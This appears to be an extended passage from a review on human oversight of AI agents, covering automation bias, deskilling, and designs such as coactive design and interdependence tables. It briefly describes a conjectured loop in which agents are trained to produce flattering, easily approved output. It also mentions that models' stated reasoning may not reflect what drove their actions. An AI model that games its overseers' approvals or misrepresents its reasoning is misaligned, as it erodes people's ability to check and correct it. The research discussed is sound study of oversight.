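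The review found both problems in experts and beginners. It concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The second conclusion seems too strong if it means that training has no effect, since commission errors fell among the crews. Experts may also be less prone to the bias than beginners. The very experienced readers of brain scans, for example, resisted false markings that swayed inexperienced ones. A fairer summary is that experience and training can reduce these errors but do not remove them.

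### When is a check worth making?

The word "complacency" implies that people should have checked more, but the human factors researcher Neville Moray doubted that this was always true. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. Someone with many instruments to watch should look only occasionally at those that rarely fail. Even if they divide their attention as well as possible, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable instrument fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove that they were complacent.

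A simple calculation shows when it makes sense not to look. A check pays only if

error rate × chance of finding the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system prepares a company's invoices and makes a serious error in one out of 1,000. Each error that goes uncaught costs the company $2,000. A reviewer who checks an invoice with an error has a 50% chance of finding it, and each check costs $2 of the reviewer's time. A check saves the company an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1, which is $1 less than it costs. The company would therefore do better if the reviewer approved every invoice unread.

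Changing one of these assumptions can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Average return on a check | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | No |
| The AI makes an error in one invoice out of 100 | $10 | Yes |
| The reviewer skims, and finds only 5% of errors | $0.10 | No |
| Each error also costs customers $8,000 | $5 | Yes, if customers' losses count |

In the last case, the company saves money by skipping checks that would be worthwhile for the company and its customers together. A reviewer inside the company can have a similar incentive. With a daily quota of invoices, the reviewer loses time on each careful check but may bear almost none of the loss from an error. Skipping checks would then be sensible for the reviewer, even though it would be complacent from the customers' point of view. People who disagree about whether an overseer was complacent are therefore partly disagreeing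 about whose losses count.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If the AI has prepared 100 invoices correctly, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3%. At 3%, a check would return $30, so 100 correct invoices are a poor reason to stop. A reviewer who checks nothing also won't notice if the error rate rises, for example after a model update. An occasional check can be worth making for what it reveals about the error rate, even if the errors it catches don't cover its cost.

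Few experiments have compared people's monitoring with the best they could do. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this comparison for a flight simulation in which one task was automated. The model scored each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. Applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But their efficiency improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliable automation makes people steadily more careless.

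### What happens when the output looks fine?

Users of AI describe neglecting checks both deliberately and by accident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it carefully. Many checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well, much as Moray would expect. One called their neglect "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed that they hadn't checked carefully only when something went wrong.

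The team then ran an experiment with 36 programmers and a coding agent. Each programmer did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A program with a silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the automatic checks that the programmers had to run. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

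Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. They then saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed the defect in 18 of 35 tasks (51%). One participant said that seeing the results made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly, so programmers at work might not improve as much.

Participants were often confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unfixed (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence hardly changed after they saw their first results. Yet a breakdown of the 43 misses shows that few participants had simply skipped checking.

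| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

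These results suggest that a reviewer who reruns the example may spend time on a check that has almost no chance of finding the error, and may come away more confident. Better checks probably take longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairs. Participants also had little reason to spend that time, since nothing depended on the programs. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious.

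A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they did one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a significant difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did about as well before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

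Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more than its successes did. Both findings could be right if failures have a strong effect that wears off quickly. In that case, an occasional failure would do little to keep someone alert while they approve hundreds of harmless permission requests from an agent.

Knowing Python seemed to help more than experience with agents. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did. To think of testing a charge against an equal refund, participants had to understand what the program was supposed to do, which frequent use of agents does not necessarily teach.

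## Does supervising a machine erode the skill that supervision needs?

People usually learn what a program or a chemical process should look like by working on it themselves, and automation takes away much of that work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that losing this practice leaves supervisors least prepared when they are most needed. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over, but researchers now apply her argument to AI.

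### How automation removes practice

Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they think operators are unreliable. This leaves operators with the hard parts of the job, including abnormal situations that nobody knew how to program for.

Operators get less practice when a machine does the easy parts of their job. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. After watching a computer do this for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

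The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual and there is little time to work out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't do that.

A company may install a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow each one in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

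Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. She argued from earlier studies of skill and memory, so her paper could not show how quickly skills fade in a particular job.

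### Five ironies of AI

Forty years later, Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that AI still has these problems and adds five more. Newer models have reduced some of them.

| Irony | How well it holds for newer models |
|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | Much weaker: models now solve many problems that are new to them |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Mostly holds: models can write out their reasoning, but it may not reflect what drove their actions |
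| The more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings | Probably stronger, because errors are rarer |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to know its limits and biases | Mostly holds |
| The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it | Slightly weaker: many products now cite sources, though people may take a citation as proof of accuracy |

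The first irony has held up least well. Endsley described ChatGPT as an excellent mimic that could only rephrase the information it had and predict the next words. This was a reason to keep people involved, since AI would need their help with anything unusual, but it now applies to fewer tasks.

The third irony applies even when the AI is capable. People can make up for an unreliable system by paying more attention when it is likely to struggle, but only if they notice that their own grasp of the situation is poor. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their situation awareness matched objective measures very poorly. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency.

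### Have pilots lost their skills?

The first people to supervise a new machine usually know how to do the job without it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would never learn. If a shop buys an AI agent to handle refunds, a clerk who has handled them for ten years may get rusty, while one hired afterwards may never learn what a suspicious claim looks like. Researchers can study skill loss by testing experienced people before and after automation, and failure to acquire the skill by comparing beginners who learn with and without the machine.

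People in aviation have worried for decades that automation erodes pilots' skills. Endsley cites reports of pilots losing manual and decision-making skills, and a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. But the accidents are weak evidence of lost skill, because a pilot in full practice can also misunderstand an autopilot.

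In 2014 Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation to test their skills. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

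Casner's team had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so the experiment cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. But it suggests that mental skills may be easier to lose than physical ones, which matters because AI mostly takes over mental work.

### The colonoscopy studies

Evidence that experts lose skill by working with AI comes mainly from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

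The team compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

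Other changes at the same time may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The records did not include how long each examination took, and the reason for referral was missing for more than a third of patients. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

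The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than they had found unaided before it was introduced, although trials generally find that such software raises detection. A change in the patients could explain why both later rates, with and without AI, were low. Another explanation, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that regular exposure to AI weakens unaided performance and so makes the software look more useful in trials than it is.

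Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be closer to complacency carrying over into unaided work, and it might disappear faster than a real loss of skill.

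Two other studies did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
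|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. Two of them also did fewer than 20 examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so both results could be right if the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI.

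The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely because doctors kept working both with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put the software in half of one hospital's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

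The overall detection rate may also be the wrong measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's overall detection rate could hold steady while their skill at finding dangerous growths got worse.

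The Polish result is therefore a reason to run better trials, but it does not establish that AI makes experienced doctors less skilled.

### Learning a skill with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop beginners from acquiring a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which programmers learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). They wrote two features, with or without an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and then took a quiz.

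The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group without it (p = 0.01). AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill programmers need to find errors in an AI's code. People without AI ran into more errors as they worked, and Anthropic suggests that they learned from fixing them.

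How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted AI users into six patterns.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 65% or more |
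| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% or more |

The groups are tiny, and the trial randomized who could use AI but not how they used it. People who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway, perhaps because they were more curious or knew more at the start.

Participants took the quiz just after coding, so the trial cannot show what they would know after months on the job. They were also told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate. But Anthropic expects agents that do more of the work to affect learning more than the chat assistant it tested.

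Similar results have appeared outside programming. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may ask for more help, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from improvement. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

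*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The paper warns that a shortfall in new skills could go unnoticed, because current data on AI adoption mostly track how people use skills they already have. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

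### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use AI agents for long periods lose the skill, attention and critical judgment needed to supervise them. They also describe a potential feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training would then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, making the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

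The evidence is much better for some steps of this loop than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who rely on AI end up with less skill | Good for beginners over short periods, conflicting for experts |
| Less skilled overseers approve more bad work | Indirect: beginners in Python fixed fewer hidden defects than advanced programmers, but these were different people |
| Approvals become training signals | Partial: developers commonly train models on human feedback, but it is unclear how much they use routine approvals of agents' actions |
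| Training on approvals makes output easier to approve without making it better | Some from chatbots, whose users prefer models that flatter them, but conjecture for agents |
| Such output weakens overseers further | Conjecture |

The slogan also overstates the evidence, because most of the studies are about using AI, not overseeing it. In the Trio trial, the people who learned least had handed the coding or debugging to the AI, while those who questioned it about its code did well. An overseer who examines an agent's work closely might therefore keep learning. The risk of losing skill is greater for someone who delegates the work and examines very little of it.

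Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, and see this as a reason not to count on human feedback to correct a model's faults. But it also weakens the loop they describe, because careless approvals can do less harm if developers rely on them less. The loop could still arise wherever a company rewards an agent for getting approval and never checks whether the approved work was good.

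### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will learn to work with agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that agents take actions, and that following a long plan as it unfolds is much harder than evaluating search results. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

Some people do seem to adapt. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom described learning new skills with AI. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. But people who can produce something with AI can't necessarily judge it, and people's reports of their own learning may be no more reliable than their ratings of their situation awareness.

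Competitive programming offers a less subjective test. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice site that does not stop people from using AI, and linked them to two international contests that ban it. The results fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice get through the contests' qualifying rounds, while those who use it in place of practice do not. Two programmers may therefore produce equally good work with AI while only one is learning, and an employer who sees only the finished work could not tell which.

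Another reply is that some skills no longer matter. Anthropic expects programmers to have less need to remember a function's exact syntax, and its quiz concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. In medicine, unaided detection might matter less if AI is always available and finds more disease. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. But an expert told the Science Media Centre that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

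Whether a skill can safely lapse depends partly on whether the work can stop when the machine fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, which means nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its pilots need to be able to fly it. Most office work is more like the processes Bainbridge described. For example, a shop can pause its refund agent and let customers wait.

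Pausing the agent helps only if someone notices that it has gone wrong. The clerk may no longer need to process refunds quickly by hand, but still needs to recognise a bad decision. For programmers, the equivalent skill is debugging, the skill in which the people who learned Trio with AI fell furthest behind.

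## What changes if person and machine are designed as one system?

Most research on complacency and lost skill looks at how a machine affects the person working with it. In the early 1980s Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed studying the two as a single unit, which they called a joint cognitive system. Under this approach, if a clerk approves a fraudulent refund, an investigator would ask why the clerk and the AI agent together reached a bad decision. The cause could be the clerk's inattention or a screen that hides the customer's history.

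### The pair as the unit of analysis

Hollnagel and Woods begin with the cognitive system, which *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Baxter, 2011) explains as a system that can control what it does and change its behaviour with experience. People, organisations and some machines qualify. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) gives their definition of a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with at least one other, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. A clerk therefore becomes part of a joint cognitive system when working with a refund agent.

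What we count as part of the system depends on what we want to explain. Studying the clerk, the agent and the screen may be enough to explain why the clerk misses errors. If we want to know why customers get the wrong refunds, we might also include the manager who sets the clerk's quota and the warehouse that records returned goods.

A joint cognitive system does well if it keeps control of its work when conditions change. Suppose two shops each get 1% of refunds wrong in an ordinary week, and then both change their refund policy. In one shop, the clerks can see that the AI agent is still applying the old policy, and they correct it that morning. In the other, the mistakes continue until customers complain. Their error rates in an ordinary week would not have shown this difference.

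Sanderson explains that researchers need to watch qualified people do realistic work with the kind of tools they would really use, because researchers cannot study the people, the tools and the demands of the work separately and then add up the results. As an example of what can happen without such studies, the National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of problems its developers discovered only in the field.

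### Why dividing up the tasks isn't enough

Fitts's comparison of people and machines is nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the comparison encouraged engineers to make people perform more reliably, like machines. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to the whole method. It assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work, but automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

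*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists some of the new work that automation creates. People have to set the machine's goals, monitor its progress and keep track of more activities at once. They also need new knowledge, and often have less context to help them use it. Someone has to supervise even a household robot that does a chore by itself.

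Automation may not reduce total work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to demand more work or faster work. Suppose a clerk handles 40 refund claims a day, at 10 minutes each. If an agent cuts the time to 4 minutes, the manager may start to expect 100 claims. The clerk is then as busy as before, but spends the day checking claims quickly instead of investigating them. A designer who only compared the clerk and the agent task by task would not predict this.

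The law is a generalisation from case studies, so it doesn't measure how often managers behave this way or how much of the saved time they take. Supporters of levels of automation have a reply to Dekker and Woods. The National Academies cite David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that levels need not be fixed, that they help predict effects on workload and awareness, and that designers must decide how much to automate anyway. This seems right, because someone has to divide up the tasks, even though Dekker and Woods give a good reason not to stop there.

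### What would make a machine a team player?

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) proposes four requirements for people and machines to work together, based on how people coordinate with each other. Team members must agree, often tacitly, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others if they have to drop out. They must be able to predict one another's actions. They must be able to redirect one another when priorities change. And they must maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions they need to understand each other's messages.

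Common ground takes effort to maintain. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, so he phoned to check.

Machines often fail to give people the information they need. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. The crew may find out only when the autopilot is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over a badly unbalanced aircraft. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that it will often sound too early or too late. An experienced human colleague would know from the situation when to speak up.

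Some of the requirements conflict. A system that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, which makes the user less willing to adapt to it. Signals and monitoring also take time, so reporting everything can make a machine as poor a teammate as reporting nothing.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully take part in such an agreement, though a future one might manage as well as a young child or a novice. Language models have made part of this much easier, because an agent can now explain its plan in plain English, ask about an ambiguous goal and accept a correction in the same conversation. Fluent communication helps less when the agent doesn't recognise that a task is beyond its abilities.

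### Coactive design

Requirements such as common ground are hard to turn into software. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for doing so, based on three properties.

- Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's status, and about the task and its surroundings.
- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
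- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Christoffersen and Woods had already argued in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Johnson and colleagues add that too much information can be as harmful as too little. Designers should provide what a particular form of cooperation needs.

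The method distinguishes two reasons for a person and a machine to cooperate. In hard interdependence, one party cannot do the job without the other. In soft interdependence, one party could do it alone but would do it better or faster with help, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. The method differs from Fitts's list mainly in looking for soft interdependence, since a person may have something to add even where the machine does a task better.

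Designers look for both kinds with an interdependence analysis table. They break the work into steps, list what each step requires, and consider who could do it and who could help. They then give each party a colour.

| Colour | For the one doing the step | For the one who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
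| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard to program reliably, so the team left it to the operator. The operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance, because signals took at least half a second to travel, so the team put a lot of work into making the walking software dependable.

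### A benefits decision, step by step

The same method applies to office work. Suppose an AI agent at a housing office prepares decisions on rent support, and a caseworker is responsible for those decisions. One claimant is a kitchen worker with irregular hours whose brother often sleeps at her flat. To qualify, her household must have an average income below $1,900 a month, excluding one-off payments. Her brother's income counts if he lives there.

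The table below shows one possible arrangement. The colours are guesses, and a real office would have to replace them with measurements of how well the agent and its caseworkers do each step.

| Step | Who does it | Who can support | What each must see | What happens if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect payslips and records | Agent (yellow: may miss a document) | Caseworker (yellow: knows what a complete file contains) | Caseworker: what the agent looked for and did not find. Agent: any document added | The caseworker asks for a missing payslip before the agent works out the income |
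| Identify one-off payments | Agent (yellow: may misread a payslip) | Caseworker (yellow: knows how local employers pay) | Caseworker: each payment beside its payslip. Agent: any correction | The caseworker reclassifies the payment and the agent recalculates |
| Establish whether the brother lives there | Caseworker (yellow: may get an incomplete answer) | Agent (yellow: can find the rule and relevant records) | Caseworker: that this fact is missing and could change the result. Agent: what the claimant said | If the caseworker is away, the claim waits and the agent does not guess |
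| Calculate the income and compare it with the limit | Agent (green) | Caseworker (red: has no time to redo every sum) | Caseworker: the result and the figures behind it. Agent: the confirmed facts | Nobody is likely to catch a mistake, so the office must test this step thoroughly beforehand |
| Decide the claim and explain why | Caseworker (yellow: may overlook evidence) | Agent (yellow: can spot conflicts with the file) | Caseworker: the evidence on both sides. Agent: the decision and reasons | The agent points out a conflict before the letter goes out, and the claimant can appeal |

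The agent and the caseworker each support the other at some point. The caseworker has no useful part in the fourth step, much as the robot's operator could not help with balance. Asking the caseworker to approve each sum would add a click but no protection.

A full analysis would also consider reversing the roles at each step. For example, the caseworker could identify the one-off payments, and the agent could point out any that seem to be missing. The analysis might include more people, too. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises current models of human-machine teamwork for assuming one person and one machine, when difficult work often involves several teams and many tools. Johnson and colleagues allow a column for any person or role, so the office could add a supervisor or a specialist in appeals.

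### How this differs from an approval button

Suppose the claimant's last three payslips are for $1,700, $1,800 and $2,500, and the third includes $600 for holiday she did not take. The agent treats the $600 as regular pay and gets an average of $2,000, which is over the limit. Without the $600, the average is $1,800, so she qualifies if her brother lives elsewhere.

With an approval button, the caseworker might see an average income of $2,000, a limit of $1,900 and a recommendation to refuse. The numbers are consistent, and the caseworker would have to open the file and redo the agent's work to find the mistake. In the design from the table, the caseworker sees the $600 beside the payslip that describes it as holiday pay. They can mark it as a one-off payment and have the agent recalculate. The agent would also have asked about the brother before recommending anything.

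Johnson and colleagues made a similar change to their robot. They first automated the grasping and lifting of the hose by replaying a recording of a successful attempt. This often failed because the robot could not detect whether it had a good grip and the operator had no chance to check. They then let the operator watch each step before the next one began. This resembled an approval button and was still inadequate, because an operator who saw a bad grip could only abandon the recording and make a new one. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

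In the contest's five hose runs, the team used 50 of these recordings and ran half of them without intervention. Operators averaged seven corrections per run. Eight of the recordings failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another method. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the older, rarely used joint-by-joint controls.

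A better screen can make a caseworker's check quicker and more likely to find the error, although a hurried caseworker may still not look at it.

Coactive design also shares some of the weakness of Fitts's list, because the caseworker has less to add once the agent's rating changes from yellow to green. The method does still allow for help that only saves time. An office can also reserve the final decision for a person as a matter of authority, which Johnson and colleagues count as a legitimate reason for interdependence, but that rule alone would not ensure that the person contributed anything.

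### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers think designers should not treat machines as teammates at all. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that computers differ so much from people that human teamwork is a poor model for them. Designers who make a computer act like a colleague may neglect what computers do well, such as searching huge databases and displaying a lot of information at once. Calling a computer a "teammate" may also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, since the computer cannot be held accountable.

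Shneiderman prefers powerful tools that people control. In his view, a system can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. A housing office that followed this advice might give caseworkers a program that finds every payslip and recalculates instantly, instead of an agent that works through the claim by itself.

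Researchers who favour teaming accept much of this. Bradshaw and colleagues say that only people can bear responsibility for the consequences of a machine's actions, and Klein and colleagues never assumed that a machine would be an equal partner. They reply that many machines already act for long periods without instructions. A camera takes a picture when the photographer presses the button, whereas an agent may process hundreds of claims overnight. Such an agent needs a way to judge when to interrupt someone and to show what it is about to do. Johnson and colleagues therefore want robots to be neither remote-controlled tools nor fully independent machines.

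For the rent claim, the two sides would probably agree on most of the screen's design, including showing the payslips and letting the caseworker correct the figures. They would disagree more about how much the agent should do unprompted and whether it should present itself as a colleague. Shneiderman seems right about responsibility, and a friendly manner could lead people to assume that an agent shares their goals. But the tool metaphor gives designers less guidance on an agent that works unattended and runs into something it was not prepared for.

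### Do these methods produce better systems?

The main weakness of this approach is that few controlled comparisons show that it leads to better systems. Coactive design's most impressive result comes from the contest, where Johnson and colleagues' team came first of 26 with 52 points out of 60, while the runners-up scored 39. The winning robot fell 12 times, as often as the runners-up's, which fits the team's explanation that they won by recovering well from mistakes.

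But the teams differed in many ways besides their design method, including their programmers, their operators and their walking software. The winners had also invented the method they were reporting on, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The contest shows that the method can help produce an excellent system, but not how much it contributed.

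The evidence is somewhat better for a related idea, automation whose level can change during a task. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared it with fixed automation or manual work. Changeable automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and measures related to safety, such as recovery from failures, by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). However, these studies tested the switching of tasks, not whether designers who analyse interdependence build better systems. Only two tested how well people did the work by hand afterwards, and the results were mixed.

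Case studies are even harder to interpret. The National Academies contrast the failure in Thailand with a study of successful clinical AI systems, whose developers had worked closely with the people who would use them. That is encouraging, but the study covered only successes, so it cannot show how many failed projects had worked just as closely with their users.

In 2022 the National Academies found few methods for analysing in detail how people and AI should work together. They called interdependence analysis promising, but said researchers still needed to develop and evaluate such methods. A fair test would be expensive because it would have to compare design teams, not just users. Several teams would each build a benefits system around the same agent, but only some would use the interdependence table. Caseworkers would then use the finished systems on claims with known errors, and researchers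 would measure how many errors the caseworkers corrected and how long they took. Until someone runs such a test, an office has good reason to use the table as a cheap way to find gaps in a design, but it should still test the resulting system with its own caseworkers.

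## When do a person and an AI together beat either one alone?

A fair test of whether people improve an AI's decisions counts both the errors they correct and the right answers they change to wrong ones. For example, a caseworker who reverses every decision an AI agent makes on rent support will correct all of its mistakes, but will also make all of its correct decisions wrong.

Whether a person and an AI do better together also depends on what we compare them with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The combination achieved augmentation, which means beating the person alone, but not synergy, which means beating both the person alone and the AI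 alone.

Augmentation, where a person with AI beats the person alone, is the right test when law or ethics rules out full automation, since the only alternative is a person without AI. If a company is free to use the AI alone, it needs synergy, where the two together beat either one alone, or some reason other than average performance to justify keeping the person.

### How good do overrides have to be?

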